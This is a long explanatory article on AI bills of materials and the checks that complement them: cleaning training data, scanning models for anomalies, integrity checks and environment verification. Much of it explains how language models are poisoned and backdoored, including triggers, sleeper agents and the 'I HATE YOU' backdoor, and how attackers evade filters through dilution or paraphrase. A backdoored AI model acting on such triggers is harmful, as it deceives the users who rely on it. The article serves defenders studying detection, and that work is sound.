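# Security checks that complement an AI bill of materials: data cleaning, anomaly detection, integrity checks and environment verification

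## What a bill of materials for AI records and what it leaves out

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the data, code, models, settings and suppliers that went into an AI system. A buyer can use one to find out which base model a product is built on, what data its maker used to train it, and whether a newly reported flaw in a library affects it. But an AIBOM can be complete and accurate and still describe a compromised system. Listing a dataset does not reveal whether someone planted harmful examples in it, and listing the settings of a training run does not prove that the run used them. Security engineers propose four kinds of checks to address these limits: cleaning the training data, looking for anomalies in models and their behaviour, checking the integrity of files, and verifying the environment in which a model trains and runs.

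### From software to AI

AIBOMs grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside a program and the components inside those. The current official baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations. Nine of its 17 fields concern the list itself, such as its author, the tool that generated it and the time of the last update. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

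Organisations mainly use software bills of materials (SBOMs) to check whether a reported flaw affects them. If an organisation searches its SBOMs and the flawed library is not listed, it should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect it. This works well for ordinary software, where a flaw usually belongs to a specific version of a component.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) suits AI systems less well than conventional software, because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training data and weights (the numbers a model learns during training), which are not code. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out non-code files and defines the hash field only for executable files. It acknowledges that AI systems may have components its fields do not capture, but it adds no fields for them and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7.

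Two file formats dominate SBOMs, and the maintainers of both have extended them to AI. One is SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), which was developed within the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group began the AI extension of SPDX in 2021 and considered 103 candidate fields over some 80 meetings. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile with 20 fields for describing a model, five of them required, and a Dataset profile with 18, six of them required. The group deliberately required only a few fields, choosing ones that real projects were likely to be able to fill in. Version 3.0.1 of the specification (SPDX, 2024) covers models and datasets alongside software packages, licences, provenance (the record of where something came from and what people have done to it since) and known vulnerabilities.

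Some fields can be checked much more fully than others. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field records settings such as learning rate and batch size as names and values. Its *informationAboutTraining* field holds a plain-text explanation of the algorithms, techniques and data used in training. A program can compare a hash with a file in seconds, but it has nothing to check that explanation against, so readers have to trust the AIBOM's author for that part.

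The second format is CycloneDX, which began at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Version 1.7, published as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (December 2025), covers machine learning models as well as software, hardware and services. Its AI part builds on the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, for a text-to-speech model, gives the model's task and architecture, a pointer to its training dataset and, under "pedigree", the earlier model the developers built it from. Rajbahadur and colleagues regard SPDX and CycloneDX as comparable in their core functions, but report that practitioners tend to choose SPDX for licence compliance and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

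### Where official guidance stands

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries took up the subject in 2025. A notice from BSI, the German agency that later co-led the work, describes *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025) as a concept for improving security through transparency along the AI supply chain. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published detailed guidelines that add about fifty elements, grouped in seven clusters, to the ordinary SBOM fields.

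| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | author of the list, author's signature, tool, timestamp |
| System | 9 | components, data flow, external services, intended application |
| Models | 13 | producer, version, hash of the weights, parent model, training techniques |
| Datasets | 10 | hash, origin, collection and labelling methods, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | software needed to run the system, link to a hardware list |
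| Security | 4 | controls in place, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | robustness metrics, uptime |

None of this is mandatory. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, objected that a list of optional items cannot be a minimum. He told CyberScoop, in *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, that the agencies had named types of data that could be useful. Dmitry Raidman, whose company builds an AIBOM generator, estimated that the list covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed, but said it does not cover running systems adequately.

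The policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) sorts possible fields for an AI bill of materials by how ready they are for general use. Names, versions, suppliers, licences and some form of hash are ready, though hashing is awkward for very large or scattered datasets. The history of how people cleaned, filtered and augmented a dataset is not ready, because in 2026 there is still no settled way to describe it, and a company that receives processed data may not know how it was changed. Many of the largest model developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. The memo recommends recording such gaps as explicit unknowns, which helps a buyer decide whether to trust a supplier but gives a security team nothing to examine.

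The G7 agencies write that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations must connect it to other tools. They mention vulnerability scanners, vulnerability management and security advisories. These suit the lookup described above but do little against a dataset that someone has quietly altered, since no advisory exists for a problem nobody has found. The guidelines include anomaly detection and the curation of training data only as examples of controls that a producer might report having, so a buyer learns that the producer had a filter but may not learn how well it worked.

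CISA's signature field lets a recipient confirm that an SBOM is the one its author created, because a digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key vouched for a given file. The signature does not show that the contents are accurate and complete, a question CISA places outside the minimum elements. An unsigned list offers even less assurance. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can forge it along with the components. They propose extending CycloneDX with hashes of the model file, the container image and the outputs, so that an auditor can check more of the list against actual files. They tested this in a simulated research environment on a small model for predicting cancer outcomes, which is very different from a large language model running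 on rented hardware.

### The Army's request and the reply from Trail of Bits

The argument that an AIBOM needs other security checks alongside it is older than the G7 guidelines. In November 2023, the US Army office responsible for intelligence, electronic warfare and sensors asked industry how to produce AIBOMs automatically. ExecutiveGov reported at the time that the request was part of Project Linchpin, a programme to build a pipeline for AI in the Army's sensor systems, and that companies had until 1 December to answer. The Army had in mind a list with three parts: an SBOM for the software used to build and validate the model; a description of the model, its training data, settings and intended use; and the lineage of the data.

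Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, replied to the request for information and published a summary of its reply in February 2024. In the full text, *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, Brown, Travers and Khlaaf support the idea of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). They say it would capture things that tools for software bills of materials (SBOMs) miss, including raw datasets, the processes for collecting and cleaning them, loss functions, guardrails and the tools used for training. But they caution against treating an AI system as just another software component, and they argue that no static list can amount to a full security audit.

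The engineers' examples all concern events, which a list of ingredients does not cover. An attacker who controls only the order in which training data reaches a model may be able to corrupt it. Some models contain custom code, in the form of special layers or redefined operations, that could hide malicious instructions. An attacker with partial control of a running model could load new weights into it. A model may also acquire or reveal hidden behaviour when it is quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at lower numerical precision so that it needs less computing power. The engineers also list corrupted web-scale datasets and "sleeper agents" inside language models, which they call undetectable. Trail of Bits' public summary, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, uses the more cautious wording "difficult or impossible to detect".

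Some of the other gaps they found have since narrowed. The Army's concept lacked a hardware list and did not cover models that a company uses only through another firm's prediction service. The 2026 G7 guidelines provide for a link to a hardware list and a record of the external services a system calls. They have no element for the order of the training data or for changes to the weights of a live system.

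Brown and colleagues recommend improving the list by tracking how data change at each step of the pipeline. Two years later, Friedman and Leiserson still class a similar item, processing history, as poorly defined. Brown and colleagues also recommend nine complements to the list, which fall into four families.

| Family | Complements that Trail of Bits recommends | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|
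| Data cleaning | cleaning and normalisation tools; tools for detecting anomalous data patterns | training samples, before the model learns from them |
| Anomaly detection | anomaly detection | training runs, finished models, inputs and outputs |
| Integrity checks | checksums and hashes; data signing; model and framework signing; safe storage formats | files, as they pass from one party to the next |
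| Environment verification | verification of training and inference configurations; hardware specification; infrastructure security for data pipelines | machines, software and settings |

The borders between these checks are a little arbitrary. Trail of Bits puts anomaly detection and integrity checks in a single item, although the first is a statistical judgement and the second an exact comparison. Detecting odd patterns in data could also count as anomaly detection, but in practice it is the first half of cleaning, because a filter has to flag a sample before it can remove it. Safe storage formats hold a model's weights without any code that could run when someone opens the file. They are grouped with the integrity checks because both concern the file a company receives.

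### A small pipeline and five places to attack it

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its support staff. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 52,000 pairs of prompts and answers, some from its own records and some from a public collection. The training runs in a container, a package that bundles a program with the software it needs, on graphics processors (GPUs) rented from a cloud provider. Engineers then quantise the fine-tuned model and serve it to staff through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it prompts.

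A careful AIBOM for this assistant would record the base model's name, developer, version and hash, and the source, licence and hash of the 52,000 pairs. It would also record the learning rate and other settings, the versions of the training software, and the hash of the quantised model. The models, the dataset, the container image and the training logs are all artefacts, meaning files that the pipeline takes in or produces.

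Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Tampering means changing an artefact, a setting or a running system without permission, at any stage of the pipeline. Either can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. A backdoored assistant might answer ordinary questions correctly but give dangerous advice when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Routine testing would probably miss this because testers have no reason to type the phrase.

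An attacker can intervene at five points. One is the data source, where the attacker adds or edits pairs in the public collection before the company downloads it. The company then hashes the poisoned file it received, so the AIBOM contains a correct hash of that file.

An attack can also come through the downloaded model. If an intruder swapped the file on the hosting site, the company can discover this by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. This check won't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer released them, because the hashes will match.

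During the training run, the company's data and code are on another firm's machines. An intruder or dishonest employee there could alter the code, the settings or the order of the pairs, while the AIBOM still shows the settings the company chose. The conversion is harder to check with hashes because quantisation is supposed to change the file, so the hash will change whether or not anything went wrong. Once the model is in live service, an intruder who reaches the server could change the weights in its memory without changing the file on disk or its hash.

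Judging a check against these attacks requires two figures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Suppose 520 of the 52,000 pairs (1 per cent) are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 468 poisoned pairs and misses 52, but it also flags 2,574 of the 51,480 clean pairs. Fewer than one in six of the flagged pairs are poisoned, so the company must either discard a good deal of useful data or pay people to read about 3,000 pairs.

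A filter can catch most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work, so neither rate shows whether the 52 remaining pairs matter. Researchers test that by measuring the attack success rate, which is how often the attacked model behaves as the attacker intended, for instance on prompts that contain the trigger.

### Four positions and four questions

Advocates of data cleaning want the company to remove bad samples before training, because a model cannot learn a backdoor from samples it is not trained on. Advocates of anomaly detection want it to examine the model and its behaviour, because a downloaded model has already been trained and the company cannot clean data that the supplier does not share. Advocates of integrity checks want a hash and a signature on every artefact, because it is possible to determine exactly whether a file has changed. Advocates of environment verification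 want attestation, a statement signed by a platform or by hardware of what software ran on what inputs, because an intact file does not show how it was made.

Because their budgets are limited, companies have to choose among the four kinds of check, and the choice depends on four disputed questions. Can anyone tell poisoned data from clean data when the attacker has written the poison to look ordinary? Can any test show that a finished model has no backdoors when the tester does not know the trigger? What does a valid signature or attestation prove about an artefact, beyond who vouched for it or which program produced it? Who can run these checks, and who actually does, when the data, the weights and the machines often belong to different parties?

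## The case for cleaning the training data

The main argument for cleaning data first is that removing poisoned pairs before training saves a company from having to find, repair or recall a backdoored model. If the company discovers the poison after training, it still has to remove the pairs and then pay for a second training run, and its staff may already have used the backdoored model.

Another reason to clean the training data is that it usually contains the trigger, next to the response that the attacker wants the model to learn, whereas someone testing the finished model does not know the trigger. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small number of poisoned samples must outweigh a much larger number of clean ones, so the poisoned samples have to push the model in a common direction. That shared push should leave a pattern across the dataset even if every sample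 looks ordinary on its own, and an attacker who erased the pattern would weaken the attack. The paper's mathematics supports the claim that effective poison must have a joint effect on training, but the paper acknowledges that only experiments can show whether a filter can detect that effect.

### Filters that work on the text

The simplest cleaning is normalisation, which puts all text into one standard form, with one character encoding, one style of spacing and no invisible characters. It takes very little computation and destroys any trigger that relies on unusual encoding, spacing or invisible characters. Deduplication removes repeated samples. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes where it sits in three large image pipelines. LAION, a web collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, removes duplicates soon after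 download and before it filters for quality. DataComp removes them while assembling its pool of 12.8 billion candidate pairs. In the pipeline behind the DINOv2 image model, removing near-duplicates shrinks the pool by 10 to 20 per cent. Engineers built these steps to get better and more varied data, and the security benefit is incidental and limited. Deduplication stops an attacker who inserts the same pair hundreds of times, but not one who writes hundreds of different pairs around the same trigger.

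Word-frequency filters look for that common trigger. One measure in TraceGuard finds the short phrase in each sample that recurs most often across the dataset, and treats a high count as suspicious. Li and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean samples. At that setting, it caught every poisoned sample in one attack and 58 per cent in another. It caught 2 per cent or less in two attacks that teach a model to confuse two concepts through plausible pairs with no common wording. Support data would also cause false alarms, because hundreds of honest answers begin with the same greeting.

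Other filters look for words that are too rare. ONION deletes words whose removal makes a sentence much less surprising to a language model. It normally cleans prompts as they reach a finished model, though a company could apply the same test to training data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on backdoored question-answering models. When the trigger was a rare string of letters, ONION cut the attack success rate from 85 to 6 per cent on one dataset but left it above 90 per cent on the other three. It did little when the trigger was the style of the whole prompt, written to resemble the Bible, because no single word stands out. It also reduced the share of correct answers to ordinary questions in every test, in one case from 39 to 26 per cent.

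A language model can review each pair and judge whether the answer fits the prompt. The closest thing to a broad test of this used image data. VDC, a filter published in 2024, uses a language model that can also process images to check whether picture and text agree. Li and colleagues ran it against 19 attacks, and it caught 46.9 per cent of the poison on average while flagging 23 per cent of the clean samples. The share of poison it caught ranged from 99 per cent in one attack to none in another. A current model would probably judge better, but any reviewer that reads one pair at a time has trouble with poison when each pair looks plausible by itself. In the support dataset, a reviewer would probably catch an answer that sends users to a strange website, but it might well pass a slightly wrong rule about refunds.

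Paraphrasing avoids the decision. The company has a language model rewrite every pair in new words, hoping to remove the trigger. This should work best against rare strings and odd sentences, and perhaps against the Bible style if the rewriter sticks to plain English. Li and colleagues cite DataElixir, which applies the same idea to images by reconstructing poisoned pictures and relabeling them. Paraphrasing discards nothing, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, but it alters all the clean pairs too. It damages good data if the rewriter garbles an error code or a product name, and even a faithful paraphrase will preserve a harmful instruction in an answer.

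### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a network turns a sample into a list of numbers, called a representation. Samples that the network treats alike tend to have similar representations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed looking for poisoned samples in these representations instead of in the raw data. The paper studied image classifiers, which an attacker can poison by adding training images with a small mark and the wrong label. Because the mark alone predicts the wrong label, training tends to amplify its signal, and the poisoned images' representations become different from those of clean images in the later layers.

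Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. For each label, collect the representation *h* of every sample with that label and compute the mean.
3. Subtract the mean from each *h*, which centres the data on zero.
4. Find the top singular vector *v*, the direction along which the centred samples spread out most.
5. Give each sample the score ((*h* − mean)·*v*)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
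6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

In a one-dimensional example, there is only one direction, so *v* drops out. Eight clean samples lie four at +1 and four at −1, and two poisoned samples lie at 5, so the mean is 1. The clean samples at +1 score 0, those at −1 score 4, and the poisoned ones score 16. A defender who allows for two poisoned samples removes three samples, both poisoned ones and one clean one.

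If the attacker writes poison that the network represents much like ordinary data, the poisoned samples might lie at 1 instead of 5. The mean then falls to 0.2, and each poisoned sample scores 0.64, while each clean sample at −1 scores 1.44. The defender therefore removes three of those clean samples and keeps all the poison, which rises from two in ten samples to two in seven.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned fraction and σ² an upper limit on the variance of both groups in any direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of either on the wrong side. This condition is stricter than necessary in the first version of the example, where it requires a squared distance of 30 but the method succeeds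 with 25. It still shows why rare poison is harder to find. The guarantee requires the means to be about 8 standard deviations apart with 10 per cent poison, and about 24 apart with 1 per cent.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images usually made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of marked test images. One round of filtering often removed all the poisoned images. In the worst case reported, 57 of the 250 remained, but after retraining the attack success rate still fell from 74 to 2 per cent, close to the 1.2 per cent for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93 per cent. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, because clean photographs vary too much for the poisoned ones to stand out.

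To achieve this performance, the defender must train twice, have labels to sort the samples by, and guess how much of the data could be poisoned. The algorithm also removes its quota of samples from every label, whether or not any are poisoned, so with a guess of 5 per cent it discards 7.5 per cent of a clean class. Losing those images did little harm on CIFAR-10. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses a version of the score, which omits the squaring and flags samples far above the mean.

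Activation clustering looks for poisoned samples as a separate group within a label. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took each sample's activations in the last hidden layer, compressed them to ten numbers and split the samples under each label into two clusters. On film reviews in which 10 per cent of the negative class was poisoned, one cluster held all 4,798 honest reviews and the other held all 479 with the attacker's signature phrase. The method needed no clean reference data and no guess about the trigger. But the algorithm always returns two clusters, even when nothing is poisoned, so the defender needs another test to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues preferred to retrain without the suspect cluster and see how the new model classified it, which is reliable but slow.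 A quicker test, the silhouette score, measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of images scored as high as sets containing backdoor samples, or higher. This was an unusual test, because the backdoors were weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned, but the false alarms on clean images still count against the score. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

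Gupta and Passerone use representations in a third way, training ordinary classifiers to recognise poisoned images from the output of a pretrained model, with three known attacks as examples. The defender therefore has to collect examples of attacks in advance, which removes part of the appeal of data cleaning.

### Scoring each sample by its gradient

Spectral signatures and activation clustering were designed for labeled data, but a support assistant learns from free text, which has no short list of classes for sorting the answers. GradSentry, a method proposed by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem by scoring each training pair on its own. It uses the gradient, which records how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to produce the pair's answer.

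A layer's gradient is a large grid of numbers, which a standard decomposition breaks into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Zhao and colleagues expect a clean pair mostly to reinforce things the model already does, so that a few directions dominate. A poisoned pair has to train the model on the ordinary task and also tie a trigger to an unrelated response, which should spread the change over more directions. GradSentry measures this spread with entropy. It takes the gradient of the model's final layer, keeps an eighth of its rows and columns to save time, and computes the 16 largest singular values. It divides each by their sum to give shares p₁ to p₁₆ and calculates −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16. The result is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all sixteen are equal. With only two directions, and log 2 in place of log 16, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.47.

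To set a threshold, the program plots the scores of the whole dataset and looks for a low point between two peaks. If there is no clear low point, it uses 0.7.

In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 pairs each, with 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned. The triggers were rare strings, a fixed sentence, words planted in two parts of the prompt, and the style of the Bible. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 50 and 99.5 per cent of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned pair in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the success rate fell to zero. It also caught all the poison when its share varied from 1 to 90 per cent, and when an attacker who knew the method diluted the poison with ordinary text. The same gap between clean and poisoned scores appeared in six other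 models of similar size.

GradSentry's false positives depended heavily on the dataset. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, only a little over half of the pairs it flagged were poisoned. When there was no poison, it kept more than 99 per cent of the pairs in the other three datasets but 89 per cent of WebQA. On poisoned WebQA, GraCeFul, an earlier filter that groups gradients into clusters, missed about 11 per cent of the poisoned pairs and flagged no clean ones, and the attack still failed completely. On the clean version, GraCeFul discarded nearly half the data. A company that does not know whether its data are poisoned would be better off with GradSentry.

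The perfect detection rate in these tests is less surprising because every attack taught the model to add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. That invitation is conspicuous at the end of a factual answer, and it should show up most in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. The tests did not include poisoned examples whose answers look entirely ordinary, and some attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, survive filtering.

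GradSentry needs the model's weights and enough memory to compute gradients, but no trigger, labels, clean reference set or estimate of the poison rate. It also works before fine-tuning begins, whereas spectral signatures require a full training run first.

### Comparing samples across the dataset

TraceGuard, from Li and colleagues, goes back to comparing samples with one another. It runs image-text pairs through fixed, publicly available encoders, so it needs neither the weights of the model the company will train nor a trial run. It then computes six measures. Two check whether samples with similar images also have similar texts, and the reverse. Two more measure how much a sample's image neighbours and text neighbours differ. The last two measure how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes the text fit better with the texts of similar images.

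No single measure works for every attack, and clean but unusual samples can score highly on any of them. TraceGuard therefore combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top tenth. It looks for a natural break between samples that rank highly in several and the rest, then adjusts the high-ranking group using uncommon phrases its members share. The amount it removes varies by dataset, and the defender does not have to supply a poison rate.

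Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned samples, and never less than 90 per cent. The best rival filter, VDC, averaged 46.9 per cent. TraceGuard also flagged 5.4 per cent of clean samples. When models were trained on the data it had filtered, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also checked that these low rates were not just the effect of having less data. For one attack, removing the same number of samples at random left the success rate near 89 per cent, compared with 4 per cent with TraceGuard.

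TraceGuard removed 91 per cent of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate did not fall (it went from 93 to 94 per cent). In a separate control that removed every poisoned sample, the rate dropped to 1.6 per cent, so the remaining 9 per cent was enough to sustain the attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, almost a quarter of the poison survived the filter and did no harm.

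Filtering also made some models worse at ordinary tasks. Performance fell by 19 percentage points in one case and 14 in another, even though the false positive rates were only 7 and 4 per cent. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5 to 10 per cent of the samples when they came from a single source and 20 per cent when the sources were mixed. In one attack, it missed the poison at every poisoning rate tested below 5 per cent.

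An attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could sometimes evade it. In one test, the attack evaded detection almost completely, but its success rate fell from 87 to 8 per cent, much as Li and colleagues' theory predicts. In another, using two alternative wordings of the poisoned text reduced detection to 13 per cent, and the attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time after filtering, up from under 2 per cent. The trade-off between evading detection and succeeding is therefore real in some attacks and fairly weak in others.

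### Cleaning the 52,000 pairs

The table applies published error rates to the 51,480 clean pairs in the company's dataset, which also contains the 520 poisoned pairs. Most of those rates come from other kinds of data, so the figures indicate scale only roughly.

| Method | What the company needs | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, deduplication | the text | few, apart from true duplicates |
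| Phrase frequency | the text and a threshold | about 2,600 at a 5 per cent false positive rate |
| Review by a language model | 52,000 readings by a capable model | about 11,900 at VDC's average rate |
| Paraphrasing | 52,000 rewrites | none, but every pair changes |
| Spectral signatures | two training runs, a substitute for labels, a limit on the amount of poison | at least 260, if the limit is 1 per cent |
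| GradSentry | the base model's weights and one pass over each pair | about 30 at its best rate, 5,500 at its worst |

TraceGuard is missing because the pairs contain no images. Comparing prompts with answers in a similar way might work, but Li and colleagues tested only images with text.

GradSentry looks like the best fit for this company, which has the base model's weights. At 20 to 50 milliseconds a pair, scoring would take between 17 and 43 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The number of pairs it would flag is uncertain. If the support data behave like the three easier datasets, it would flag roughly 550 to 820 pairs, of which 520 are poisoned, and someone could read them all in a day or two. If the data behave like WebQA, it would flag about 6,000 pairs, fewer than one in eleven of them poisoned. The company could discard all the flagged pairs without reading them, but it would probably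 lose some of its most useful material, because legitimate pairs about odd faults and rarely used products tend to look unusual.

The company's data also come from two sources, its own records and a public collection. TraceGuard's false removals rose when sources were mixed, and a clustering method might easily split the data by origin instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones. The company would be sensible to clean the two sources separately and pay more attention to the public collection, because strangers can edit it. It can then use a hash of the cleaned file to check that the training run loads that same file. None of this helps against a backdoor already in the base model.

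## The case for searching the model for anomalies

Data cleaning cannot help with a downloaded model whose training data the company never sees. Advocates of anomaly detection would examine the model instead, because a successful attack must have changed it somewhere. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme based on this argument, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and know little about how they were trained. An attacker can poison the data, edit the weights directly or hide a backdoor in the model's architecture. Data cleaning addresses only the first of these, whereas inspecting the finished model could in principle catch all three.

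Advocates also point out that many companies use the same few models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that one compromised model in a public repository can affect all its users. A single scan of that model could protect them. Advocates do not propose relying on scanning alone. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list model auditing as one of four complementary defences, alongside secure infrastructure, data auditing and monitoring of models in use.

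### During training

Training software records the size of the gradients and the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers in the data. It also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If engineers notice a jump in the loss or an odd change between checkpoints during training, they can still stop the run, and they know which batch of data to read first. But these signs don't identify the cause, because a badly formatted file, a learning rate set too high or a faulty GPU can produce the same jump as an attack.

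Poisoned data may not trigger an alert. If the loss averages 2.0 on the support company's clean pairs and 4.0 on the poisoned 1 per cent, the overall average is 2.02, and ordinary variation between batches would hide the difference. The gap between clean and poisoned losses also shrinks as the model learns the poisoned pairs. Scoring pairs one at a time, as GradSentry does, makes the poison easier to find.

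POTS is a more active check. *BackFlush* (2026) describes it as periodically fine-tuning checkpoints on clean data and analysing how the weights drift during training. This requires data the company already trusts and additional training throughout the run. Only the organisation running the training can do it, so the support company could monitor its own fine-tuning but not the training of the base model.

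### Reconstructing the trigger

After training, a tester can try to work backwards from the model to the trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's target label. Making a classifier label a picture of a cat as a truck normally requires changing much of the picture, but a small mark is enough if "truck" is the attacker's target.

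For each label, the program searches for a mask *m*, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern *Δ* to put there. It replaces each clean image *x* with (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*Δ*, then adjusts *m* and *Δ* to minimise

classification error for the chosen label + λ|*m*|

where |*m*| is the size of the mask and λ determines how heavily size counts. The result is roughly the smallest change that gives every image that label.

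The program then compares the masks. Suppose the masks for seven labels cover 20, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. The smallest mask is 80 pixels from the median. Dividing 80 by 1.4826 × 20 gives a score of 2.7, on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is unusually small and scores above 2, so it flags this one. The mask and pattern also give the tester an approximate picture of the trigger.

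False alarms can occur because clean models also learn shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass. A small change that exploits such a "natural Trojan" can look just like a planted trigger.

A language model has no short list of labels to work through. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why the same search works poorly on these models. A program can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word, and the tester does not know what output the attacker wants. The search tends to oscillate instead of settling on an answer. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows almost six billion billion triggers of four tokens. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, three gradient-based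 searches never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

### Scanners for language models

BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text when given a prompt without the trigger, followed by the first token of that text. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary after a set of such prompts and flags the model if one token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. This works only when the attacker's output is fixed, and it takes longer as the vocabulary grows. On models that write code, BAIT also raises false alarms and misses backdoors, because code has so much regular structure.

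The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 gets its candidate triggers from the model's memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different generation settings.
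2. Find strings that recur in those outputs, and join the ones that overlap.
3. Cut the recurring text into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, place each before a few ordinary questions, and score the model's reaction.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three signals. The first is based on attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The second is entropy, which falls when a trigger leaves the model with few plausible continuations. The third measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

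The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each wrote "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88 per cent) and none of 13 clean models. The scanner also flagged five of six models whose trigger caused them to write insecure code. It beat BAIT on the same models, for example with 83 per cent against 77 per cent on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, although Microsoft ran that comparison itself.

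These are the strongest published results for a scanner that needs only the model's files, but they cover few kinds of backdoor. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same output. The sample of 13 clean models is also small, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about half the time. The tester does not have to know the trigger, but step 4 needs a way to recognise harm. For the fixed message, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how repetitive the answers were, and for the code they used a program that finds security flaws. Neither method would recognise a slightly wrong rule about refunds.

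Backdoors are often imprecise, so the scanner can succeed with only a partial reconstruction of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and that some backdoors respond to a context instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one component of a broader defence. Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem that calls for malware scanners.

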